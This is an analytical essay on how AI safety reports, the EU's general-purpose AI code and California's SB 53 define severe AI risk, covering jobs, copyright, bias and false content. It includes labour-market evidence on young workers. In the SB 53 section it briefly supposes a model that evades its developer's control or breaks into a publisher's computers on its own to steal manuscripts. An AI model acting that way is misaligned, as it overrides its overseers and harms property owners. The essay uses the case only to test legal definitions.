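The second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), published in February 2026, covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than in 2025, and lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the subjects the earlier edition had addressed. It also drops the chapters on the global divide and market concentration. It covers only two systemic risks, keeping the one to labour markets and adding a chapter on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to form their own judgements and act on them.

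In his foreword, Bengio writes that the team narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, for two reasons. A rigorous review is especially valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the introduction, policymakers are in the hardest position where scientific understanding is thinnest, because measures they choose early may not work, and the damage may come before they have proof.

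Bengio and colleagues also appeal to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit. It emphasised safety risks at the frontier of AI, such as misuse and loss of control, but also recognised broader effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. It can therefore justify the scope of either edition.

The UN panel had hardly begun work when the safety report referred to it. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. According to Minkara, of the UN Information Center in Washington, its 40 members began their three-year terms on 12 February 2026, the same month the report's second edition appeared. Nobody could yet know how thoroughly the panel would cover the subjects the report was leaving to others.

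### Why jobs stayed and copyright went

Harm to jobs fits the new criteria well because its size depends on how capable AI becomes. The labour chapter estimates that AI could do or assist with tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. Bengio and colleagues report that national studies from Denmark and the United States have found no effect on overall employment so far, though several other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in exposed occupations.

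Some economists expect AI to have modest effects on jobs, with new work replacing the old, as it did after earlier waves of automation. Those waves caused serious hardship for displaced workers before wages rose. Other economists argue that AI could greatly reduce wages and employment if it outperforms people at nearly every task. Bengio and colleagues trace much of the dispute to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether it will create new kinds of work for them. The speed of progress and adoption also matters, since slow change gives workers and governments time to adjust.

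A review of frontier capabilities can inform at least one of those assumptions. It can do much less for copyright, where the main dispute, over copying without permission, is for courts and legislatures to settle. The copying also happened with older, weaker models, so it isn't especially a frontier problem. This probably best explains the different treatment of the two subjects.

The frontier criterion seems to have guided the choice of topics, but it doesn't explain the whole list. The chapter on criminal uses of AI-generated content stayed, although Bengio and colleagues say that the evidence of harm from AI-generated media is now robust. The autonomy chapter relies largely on evidence about how people use AI today. In one study it cites, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of working with it. Whether anyone can reliably remove memorised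 text from a model is still an open scientific question, but that topic was dropped along with copyright.

Including jobs in a safety report has also done little to produce tools for protecting them. The labour chapter mentions two technical measures, slowing AI deployment so that workers can adapt and favouring systems that create new tasks for people. But according to the chapter, it is often difficult to predict whether a given system will replace workers or help them. Tests of AI on real work tasks may indicate which occupations are most exposed, but they don't reliably predict employment or wages. The chapter offers no firmer support for ordinary labour policy, since studies of retraining show mixed results. Its remaining advice is mostly to monitor adoption, employment and wages, and to keep policy adaptable.

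### False information in several chapters

The 2026 edition has no separate chapter on false information. It covers deliberate deception under influence and manipulation, which it groups with the risks from malicious use, and a model's own fabrications under reliability, which it groups with malfunctions. Faked voices used for fraud come under criminal activity, and the effect of AI errors on what people believe comes under autonomy. This division makes sense for anyone looking for a remedy, because deliberate propaganda and chatbot errors need different responses.

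The evidence on manipulation is stronger in the laboratory than outside it. In one experiment with 1,242 people, participants shifted their beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system and by 9 points after talking to a person. But Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or unusually effective in real life. Only around 1% of social media content flagged as misleading was classified as AI-generated. Bengio and colleagues suggest that reaching an audience often costs more than writing the message, and that people who hear competing views are harder to persuade.

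Developers could train models to produce only true statements, but they would first have to define truth, which raises the problem of who has the authority to do so. The training can also reward deception that is harder to detect. Labels on AI-generated content have not reduced manipulation, and people who know AI well are as easy to deceive as everyone else.

The chapters on influence and autonomy cover whether people can trust what they read. In 2025, the separate question of who pays for reporting came up in the copyright chapter. A newspaper losing readers to accurate AI summaries involves no manipulation or malfunction, so this harm was no longer covered once the copyright chapter was dropped.

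### From safety to security in Britain

The British institute began with a remit that was broad on paper. In November 2023 the government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, which evaluated advanced models, into the AI Safety Institute. According to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it would test models before and after release and explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. This seems to conflict with Alondra Nelson's complaint that Britain narrowed the meaning of safety when it set up the institute.

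Early appointments and statements also suggest a broad remit. In its third progress report, the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead its work on societal impacts. Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit, told a House of Commons committee that he considered unacceptable bias by an AI a safety risk. He argued that AI would become part of all social and economic processes, so its social harms would matter too.

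Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He added that the change matched public expectations of such an organisation, and that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months.

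The strongest argument for his decision is about competence and trust. Testing whether a model helps someone build a weapon takes rare skills and access to secret information, and few other public bodies have both. A government laboratory that graded models on contested speech would invite accusations of censorship, which could damage its work on weapons. Kyle didn't make the second point, but American safety advocates expressed a similar fear in 2024.

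Kyle's appeal to public expectations is weaker. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which included British participants, misinformation and job losses were among the top worries about AI, though people may worry about jobs without expecting a testing laboratory to protect them. Kyle also cited the 2025 safety report on the danger that models themselves might pose, but the same report described bias as a malfunction that causes concrete harm, including discrimination in how people receive resources.

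The new remit still covered some social harms if they were crimes. Kyle set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Voice-cloning fraud therefore remains within the institute's focus, but a model that ranks job applicants unfairly doesn't, even if it harms more people, because nobody intended the result. Kyle's letter didn't mention lost jobs, copyright or the finances of the news media. It also left out misinformation, which the government had named in 2023, so its place in the new remit was unclear.

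The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of AI, objected to the exclusion of bias and warned that harms the government had promised to tackle could go unaddressed. Kyle replied, in effect, that his department would handle them elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI safely and responsibly. Neither seems to replace a laboratory that examines new models before release. Such a laboratory could find a bias in a widely used model once, so that each employer or bank adopting the model would not have to find it separately.

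The institute has kept an indirect link to the subject of jobs. Some of its staff served in the secretariat of the 2026 safety report, which has chapters on labour markets and autonomy. They provided administrative support, and the report's independent writers controlled the content.

### What the UN panel picked up

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and some other members had also worked on the safety report. Most of the dropped subjects reappeared in the panel's report.

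| Subject | Safety report, January 2025 | Safety report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Chapter | Chapter | Part of the economic findings |
| Copyright | Chapter | Dropped | Two passing mentions |
| Bias | Chapter | Dropped | Treated as a human rights issue |
| Privacy | Chapter | Dropped | Treated as a human rights issue |
| Environment | Chapter | Dropped | One paragraph of findings |
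| Concentration of AI development | Two chapters | No chapter | A main finding |
| False information | Chapter on manipulating public opinion | Spread over several chapters | A main finding |

The panel often covers these subjects more briefly than the 2025 safety report did. The environment took up 11 pages of that report, while the panel covers energy, water, emissions, minerals and electronic waste in a paragraph. However, the panel's report is preliminary, and its members write that they focused on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks.

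Bias and privacy are now framed differently as well as covered elsewhere. The 2025 safety report treated bias as a defect of the model, to be reduced through better training. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats it as a possible violation of the right to non-discrimination, and points out that discrimination is illegal in most jurisdictions. It recommends human rights impact assessments throughout an AI system's life, and cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities as a basis for them. This is much closer to the policy framing because the standard comes from existing law.

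The panel's members use both framings, depending on the harm. For public debate, they blame design, because developers' training choices and platforms' choices about what to promote affect how persuasive false content is and how widely it spreads. They want regulators to look beyond individual posts to the systems that target and amplify them. For jobs, they emphasise skills, workplace organisation and labour-market institutions. They contrast the United States, where young workers in occupations exposed to AI have lost ground, with Denmark, where effects on employment, hours and wages are close to zero, and conclude that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That conclusion may be right, but the comparison supports it only weakly, because the American figure covers only young workers and a national American study also found no overall effect.

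The panel gives one sentence to economic harm to the news media, observing that AI-mediated news may affect the financial sustainability of journalism. It says little more about copyright. It mentions legal clarity on copyrighted training data as one of the conditions that attract private investment in computing infrastructure, which concerns developers more than authors. It also asks how copyright, liability, competition and safety law can adapt to models that change weekly, and lists this among the questions that may deserve deeper study.

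Narrowing the safety report therefore moved most of the subjects elsewhere but nearly lost copyright. Authors can still sue, but a court decides what one company did and what it owes. It has no reason to investigate whether blocked crawlers are harming web archives, or whether fear of lawsuits keeps safety researchers from learning what models trained on. These side effects reach people who aren't parties to any case, and a scientific review was well placed to study this part of the 2025 chapter.

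The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could still return to these topics. On the web page for its *Preliminary Report*, it promises shorter briefs on fast-moving issues and an annual report in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027. The United Nations (2026) describes the annual report as the panel's first comprehensive report. The fullest account of copyright from either body is still the chapter that Bengio's team finished in December 2024.

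## What European and Californian law count as a severe AI risk

Lawmakers have to decide in advance which harms trigger which duties, so that companies know what the law expects of them. In 2025 the European Union wrote separate rules for copyright and for severe risks, while California passed a law that deals only with severe risks. Mass layoffs could in theory count as a severe risk under the EU's rules, but not under California's.

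### Copyright duties for all providers, safety duties for a few

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets two levels of duty for companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market. All of them must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, however capable their models are. Companies with the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the dangers of those models and report serious incidents. A model belongs to this group by default if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

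Companies can show that they meet these duties by signing a voluntary code, which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code in three chapters, according to its web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, and the one on safety and security applies only to providers of the most advanced models. In a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, its drafters said they expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to limit the safety duties to risks specific to the frontier.

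The copyright chapter contains a single commitment, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website under *AI Act Documents*. Signatories will draw up a copyright policy, keep it up to date and carry it out. In particular, they must respect opt-outs under a 2019 EU directive, which lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for computer analysis unless the owner has reserved their rights.

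The first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, outlined such a policy. Providers' crawlers would obey robots.txt, the file where website owners list pages that crawlers may not copy. Providers would take reasonable steps to avoid piracy sites and to keep products built on their models from reproducing protected works. A provider that also ran a search engine would have to ensure that sites blocking its AI crawler did not become harder to find in its search results. Otherwise, newspapers might have to let the provider copy their articles to keep the readers who find them through search.

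These duties apply regardless of how dangerous a model is or how much money an author has lost, and authors do not have to prove harm. But the copyright chapter contains no commitment to withhold a model.

Signatories of the safety chapter commit to identifying a model's systemic risks, estimating how likely and how severe each one is, and deciding whether it is acceptable. They may develop, sell or use the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they have to reduce the risks and assess the model again, and if necessary withhold, restrict or recall it. This is the most complete official version of the safety framing, so the meaning of "systemic risk" matters.

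### Three conditions for a systemic risk

Unlike the International AI Safety Report, EU law starts from the abilities of the most advanced models when it defines a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) quotes the legal definition, and the drafters of the safety chapter derived three essential characteristics from it:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
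- It has a significant impact on the EU market. Under the Act, this can be because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- The impact can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it and on to their customers.

Six other characteristics help qualify a risk as systemic but are not required. The risk may grow as models become more capable, or as more people use them. It may develop faster than anyone can respond, set off other risks, or be very hard to reverse. A few people or events may also be able to cause disproportionate damage.

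Signatories must always treat four risks as systemic: that a model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, that people lose control of it, that it enables large-scale cyberattacks, and that it enables harmful manipulation. For anything else, each company compiles a list of possible risks and uses the characteristics to decide which are systemic.

Companies compiling that list have to draw on a set of examples that includes economic security, false content, discrimination, privacy, the environment and the concentration of power, but not copyright. A company therefore has to consider false reports and, under the broad heading of economic security, presumably lost jobs, though it can still conclude that neither is a systemic risk of its model.

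### Lost jobs

Suppose call centres across Europe replace most of their staff with AI agents. The layoffs are specific to high-impact capabilities only if less advanced models could not have done the work. Many layoffs would not meet this condition, because employers take years to adopt a technology and the most advanced models keep improving in the meantime. By the time the layoffs peak, the call centres may be using an old model or a rival developer's cheaper equivalent.

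But providers have to assess a model before release, when its abilities are still new. If a model is the first that can run a call centre unaided, its provider can foresee the layoffs and cannot easily blame them on older technology. The same job losses could therefore meet the condition in the year a model appears but not three years later.

The conditions on impact and spread are easier to meet. Layoffs in several industries would have a significant impact on the European market, and a provider can sell one model to thousands of software firms that build it into products for employers. Job loss clearly has two of the characteristics that count in favour but aren't required, since it grows as models become more capable and as more firms use them. People disagree about how fast it would happen, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades. Job loss could also spread to other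 parts of the economy if people without wages spend less. It doesn't fit the characteristic of a few actors causing disproportionate damage, because thousands of employers make the decisions.

A careful provider could therefore decide either way. If it decided that job loss is a systemic risk, it would face the harder problem of defining an acceptable level. For risks outside the fixed list of four, it may use criteria other than levels of model capability, but the code gives no guidance on how many lost jobs would be too many. A company whose customers pay for automation is poorly placed to set that limit, even if it has to justify its choice to the AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees these rules.

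The code's example safety measures, which include filtering training data, teaching a model to refuse requests and opening access in stages, wouldn't help much either. Staged access might give workers time to prepare, but none of these measures retrains anyone or replaces a lost wage. The case for including jobs is better if the aim is to inform regulators. A provider may know months before a labour ministry that a model can do a certain kind of work, and the code gives it a reason to write that down for a regulator.

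### Copied works

Copyright infringement does not meet the condition on high-impact capabilities. Developers also copied protected works to train much weaker models, and the copying happens before a new model has any capabilities.

The case for memorisation is somewhat stronger. In its comments on the first draft, CDT Europe (2024), the Brussels office of the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, cited research showing that memorisation grows significantly with a model's capacity. That the risk increases with capability supports the case but doesn't settle it. Models well behind the frontier also store and repeat text, so the risk is not specific to the frontier.

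Copyright infringement might well meet the other two conditions. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property, so a provider could hardly argue that mass infringement affects no fundamental right. A model that can recite a novel also passes that ability on to every product built on it. But a risk must meet all three conditions, and copyright infringement fails one. Its absence from the examples is consistent with this.

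Excluding copyright from systemic risk harms authors less than it seems to. If copyright were a systemic risk, only 5 to 15 companies would have to consider it, and each would decide how much infringement was acceptable. The copyright chapter applies to every provider and doesn't leave that decision to them. Authors would gain only the possibility of a provider withholding a model to protect them, which no company seems likely to do.

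One part of the safety chapter may cover copyright anyway. Signatories have to report a serious incident within 15 days if their model led to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or to serious harm to property. On a broad reading, that would include a model reproducing thousands of protected books, though the drafters probably had other cases in mind.

### False content

Under the test, false content is of two kinds: what people make with a model and what the model makes up itself. People could produce false news articles with models that are now years old, and a model's own inventions are more a weakness than an advanced ability. A chatbot that wrongly reports a bank failure could do serious damage and spread it through many products, but the damage would not be specific to frontier models. The drafters list a tendency to "hallucinate" among the possible sources of systemic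 risk, so a provider has to consider it but doesn't have to find that the risk is systemic.

Manipulation is on the fixed list, defined as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. Examples include personalised targeting and long conversations in which people can't tell that they are being influenced. The most advanced models are plausibly better at this. Sending a skilled AI persuader to talk to a million voters would count, but a campaign of false articles written by an old model would not.

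The drafters included manipulation and left out chatbot errors, although such errors are common and the International AI Safety Report found few signs of widespread manipulation in real life. They chose the risk more closely linked to frontier AI.

A newspaper's loss of readers to accurate AI summaries falls outside both kinds. A provider could list it only as a matter of economic security, and it would then fail to qualify for the same reason as copying, because summarising an article is not an advanced ability.

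### How the list of risks shrank

Independent experts, whom the Commission had appointed as chairs and vice-chairs, cut the fixed list to four risks over three public drafts.

| Version | Risks every covered provider must treat as systemic | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation, including loss of trust in the media; large-scale discrimination | Providers may add some, such as harm to economic stability |
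| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks; weapons; loss of human oversight; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Providers must consider some, including harm to economic stability |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Optional, now including discrimination |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Providers must draw on examples, including economic security, false content and discrimination |

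The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the wording about trust in the media. It still covered election interference and campaigns that distort public discourse, but now tied these to high-impact capabilities such as persuasion. The drafters' explanation of the changes did not mention the media, but they did publish the considerations behind the list of risks. A risk should be specific to advanced capabilities, major international frameworks should recognise it, and model providers should be able to assess it meaningfully. Loss of trust in the media fits the last consideration poorly, because a developer testing a model cannot measure how much it will reduce general confidence in newspapers.

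The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed discrimination from the fixed list of risks. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, the draft made risk tiers (the graded levels at which a company has to act) compulsory for risks on that list and optional for the others.

One reason the drafters gave was that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the EU's data protection law and its rules for online platforms. They also wrote in their explanation of the draft that they wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. Tech Policy Press reports that a participant in a workshop for civil society groups spoke of reducing the demands on AI companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation.

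The argument about existing frameworks is the weakest, because it lets companies' own ideas of safety set the public definition. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that only one of the company frameworks in question made a meaningful attempt to deal with human rights and child abuse material. Its signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the European Writers' Council. WITNESS (2025), a video and human rights organisation, complained that the changes would damage the information environment and make AI-generated content harder to detect.

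### Criticism from two sides

CDT Europe had criticised the first draft for the order in which it listed risks and for defining some of the later ones loosely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, although the group saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger from existing technology. Discrimination came last and was described narrowly, despite extensive research showing that existing models were biased. The group called this order "backwards". Its doubts about weapons and cyberattacks concerned the models of 2024, and such judgements date quickly, but its point about bias did not depend on what later models could do.

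The other criticism concerned free expression. CDT Europe considered "loss of trust in media" vague, with little evidence that it causes severe harm. Every political or advertising campaign tries to persuade people, and what someone calls disinformation often depends on their politics. A company that had to limit such a risk might suppress legitimate speech to be safe. The group asked for narrower definitions and for measures that don't require a company to judge what a text says.

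Taken together, the comments asked the drafters to broaden the risk of discrimination and narrow the risks to public debate. The drafters narrowed the risks to public debate but demoted the risk of discrimination. The final wording on manipulation is closer than the first draft to what CDT Europe wanted. Defenders of free speech have good reason to prefer it, though editors worried about public trust in the press have less reason to be pleased.

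CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) examines the drafters' claim that other laws would fill the gap. Most duties in the AI Act that concern fundamental rights apply to AI systems, meaning finished products, and not to the models inside them. A firm that builds recruitment software on a general-purpose model, for example, has to manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or technical information. If the model marks down applicants who write in a dialect, the firm can do little about it. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and contains no duty to assess fundamental rights.

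CDT also disputed the reading of the law behind the demotion. It argued that wide use of the biggest models should be enough to make a risk systemic, even if smaller models pose the same risk. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory passages at its start, support this to some extent, since they list harmful bias and privacy among the risks and describe systemic risk as growing with both capability and reach. But the definition itself requires a risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and the drafters' reading follows that wording more closely. CDT's best evidence was a study in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. The harm in that study grew with capability, but smaller models can cause it too.

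The claim about other laws fits job losses poorly. The laws that the drafters named cover some uses of AI at work, such as software that selects job applicants, but none of them deals with job losses. EU law does require employers to consult workers' representatives before large-scale redundancies, which gives some support to treating job losses as an ordinary policy problem. But that duty falls on each employer separately, and it gives labour ministries no information about what the next model will be able to do.

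The final code partly addressed the critics' objections. Providers can no longer treat the other risks as purely optional, because they have to work through the examples. But a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities, which gives providers an easy reason to drop most of the examples.

### xAI signs one chapter and Meta signs none

A company can sign one chapter of the code and refuse another. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole code, including Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and OpenAI. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own safety framework before the code was final. Meta did not sign any of the chapters. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright rules an over-reach.

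xAI's choice probably has to do with cost. Under the safety chapter, a company largely sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, while a copyright policy limits what it may train on from the start. The choice also shows what the separation achieved. A quarrel over copyright did not cost the Commission xAI's commitments on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as it might have done if all these subjects had been in one chapter. The drawback is that a company can now sign up to AI safety while resisting authors' claims, which is close to what critics mean by safety-washing.

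Companies that refuse to sign the code still have the same legal duties. The Commission requires xAI to show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies with the Act on transparency and copyright. Meta has to show compliance without relying on any of the code. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, so the main disadvantage of not signing is inconvenience, at least until an investigation starts.

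The Commission has been able to start an enforcement action only since the summer of 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026. In September 2026, the Commission's page on the code reported no enforcement action. This is weak evidence that none had begun, since only weeks had passed and the page is mainly a guide to the code and its signatories.

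The AI Office also chairs a taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply the code. At its third meeting, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, members discussed how to predict when models will reach dangerous levels of ability and how to assess manipulation. Manipulation is the only risk to public debate on the fixed list, and companies were still working out how to measure it.

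### California's closed definition

California enacted its law on frontier models, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in September 2025. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, but the state does not set a level of risk at which they must stop. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

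The definition of catastrophic risk is much tighter than the European test. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
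- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A harm therefore has to be large enough, arise from one incident, and involve one of the listed kinds of conduct.

### A billion-dollar copyright loss

Copyright losses can exceed California's threshold, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books did. Californian legislators defined property as "tangible or intangible", which should include copyrights. But infringement may not be "damage to, or loss of, property", because the author still owns the copyright afterwards. Even if a court counted the author's lost income, two obstacles would remain.

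Training on protected works is hard to describe as a single incident, because a developer gathers millions of works from many sources over months or years, and each owner has a separate claim. Downloading one huge pirate library is arguably one incident, but the decisive requirement is that the model itself must act. When a developer collects training data, its employees and their crawlers do the copying, and the model doesn't exist yet.

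A finished model that reproduces novels for its users is acting, perhaps without meaningful oversight. But this would qualify only if it were theft, and American law generally treats copyright infringement as a different wrong. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a federal law on stolen goods did not cover bootleg records merely because they infringed copyright.

The result would change if a model broke into a publisher's computers on its own initiative and stole unpublished manuscripts worth more than $1 billion. This would be a cyberattack and probably theft, and it would meet every condition. Authors might lose the same amount in both cases, but only the second would fall within the law, because of how the model behaved. Safety teams can test for that kind of conduct.

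### Mass layoffs and false reports

Layoffs fail nearly every part of the test, though the losses could be large enough. If AI replaced 20,000 workers who each earned $50,000 a year, they would lose $1 billion in pay in the first year. But future wages are not ordinarily property that a worker owns, losing a job isn't a physical injury, and separate decisions by hundreds of employers don't make one incident. Most importantly, dismissing staff is not on the list of conduct. It doesn't fall into the category of unsupervised crimes, because it is generally lawful and managers decide on it.

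False reports would qualify only in unusual cases. An article invented by a chatbot might start a bank run that cost investors more than $1 billion, but inventing an article is not one of the listed acts. An AI agent that committed fraud by itself could qualify if it took more than $1 billion in one incident, because the definition of theft includes theft by false pretences. The slow loss of an audience or of public trust would never qualify.

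There are good reasons for such a narrow definition. Developers can tell in advance what to look for, and no official has to decide which news is false or which layoffs are excessive. The legislators wrote that they wanted targeted interventions that balance the technology's benefits against its risks. California also had less freedom than the EU to legislate on copyright, which is mainly a federal matter in the United States.

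A drawback of California's definition of catastrophic risk is that only a new law could extend it to lost jobs or copied books. A European provider that foresaw mass layoffs from a new model could list them as a systemic risk, and the AI Office could question a provider that left them off its list. A Californian developer could describe the same layoffs in its framework, but the state could not treat them as a catastrophic risk. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

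## Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

European regulators can at most question a developer about job losses, and Californian law doesn't count job losses as a severe risk, so for now they are mainly a matter for labour policy. How well labour policy can cope depends on how AI reduces employment, how much it has already done so, and whether existing help reaches the people who lose out. The clearest signs of damage in 2026 are among workers in their early twenties, and most of the damage comes from employers hiring fewer of them.

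### When automation costs jobs and when it adds them

When a machine takes over part of a job, the employer needs fewer hours of work for each unit it sells, which economists call displacement. The machine also lowers costs. If competition makes firms pass on the saving, prices fall, customers buy more, and firms need more hours of work. New tasks may appear, such as checking the machine's output. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French treasury (DG Trésor), nobody can yet tell whether these effects outweigh displacement, because too little time has passed and few firms have adopted AI on a large scale.

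Suppose 100 bookkeepers in a town serve 1,500 small businesses. Each client needs 10 hours of work a month and pays €500 for it. AI then cuts the work by 40%, to 6 hours per client. If the number of clients stays the same, 60 bookkeepers can do all the work and 40 lose their jobs. But suppose that labour is the only cost and competition also pushes the price down by 40%, to €300. All 100 bookkeepers then keep their jobs if the number of clients rises by 67%, to 2,500, because 2,500 clients at 6 hours each need as much work as 1,500 at 10 hours.

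The effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to a change in price. At an elasticity of exactly one, a price cut leaves total spending unchanged. Before the change, the town spent €750,000 a month on bookkeeping (1,500 clients at €500), and 2,500 clients at €300 spend the same. An hour of bookkeeping still costs €50, so the same spending pays for the same number of hours. Employment in the example therefore rises or falls with total spending. If the elasticity is below one, customers buy somewhat more but spend less in total, and jobs disappear. If it is above one, they spend more and firms hire.

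| Elasticity of demand | Clients after the price cut | Bookkeepers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1,940 | 77 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 100 |
| 1.5 | about 3,230 | 129 |

If the elasticity *e* is the same at every price, the number of jobs is multiplied by 0.6^(1 − *e*), where 0.6 is the share of the work that remains.

The price cut is the least certain step. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 firms surveyed by the Banque de France in early 2026 expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If the bookkeepers' price fell by only 20%, to €400, keeping everyone employed would require an elasticity of about 2.3. If it didn't fall at all, 40 bookkeepers would lose their jobs. The firms' owners might spend the extra profit elsewhere, which would create work in other trades but probably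 not for bookkeepers.

According to the French statistics office, Insee (2026), employment in computer programming turned down over the previous two years in both France and the United States, while the value the industry produced kept rising. So far, this fits an elasticity of demand below one. Demand for software might still catch up, as customers need time to think of new uses for cheaper software.

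Insee also found that most of the adjustment in programming employment fell on young entrants. Automation can change who gets the jobs even where total employment holds up. If AI takes over the data entry that trainee bookkeepers used to do, a firm can take on more clients, which creates work for experienced staff who can advise them, but the firm may stop taking trainees. This would not show up in figures for a whole occupation, so studies need to separate workers by age.

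### American payroll records

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. The three Stanford economists first published their findings in August 2025 and updated them a year later. Their data cover the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and include between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI can do or speed up, and divided them into five groups.

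Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so 19% is not the share of jobs lost. Total employment in this age group fell by only 2%.

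Experienced workers had no comparable gap, whereas an ordinary slump in, say, software or banking would normally hurt older employees too. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% in the whole sample, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread displacement.

The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than other young workers did. Base pay hardly differed between exposed and less exposed jobs, although the records do not include bonuses and shares.

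The best evidence that AI is involved comes from data published by the AI developer Anthropic, which show what tasks people use its model Claude for and whether they hand a task over completely or work on it with the model. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over. There was no such pattern in occupations where people mostly worked with Claude, and the link between automation and employment was weaker for older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at reproducing codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals. New graduates have mostly this kind of knowledge, while experienced staff also have tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice.

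The economists call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of their own checks weaken the case that it did. When they compared only the most and least exposed occupations, the difference was 18 percentage points, but it fell to 9 once they accounted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. But AI could equally be hurting graduates because it can supply the knowledge universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists want to measure.

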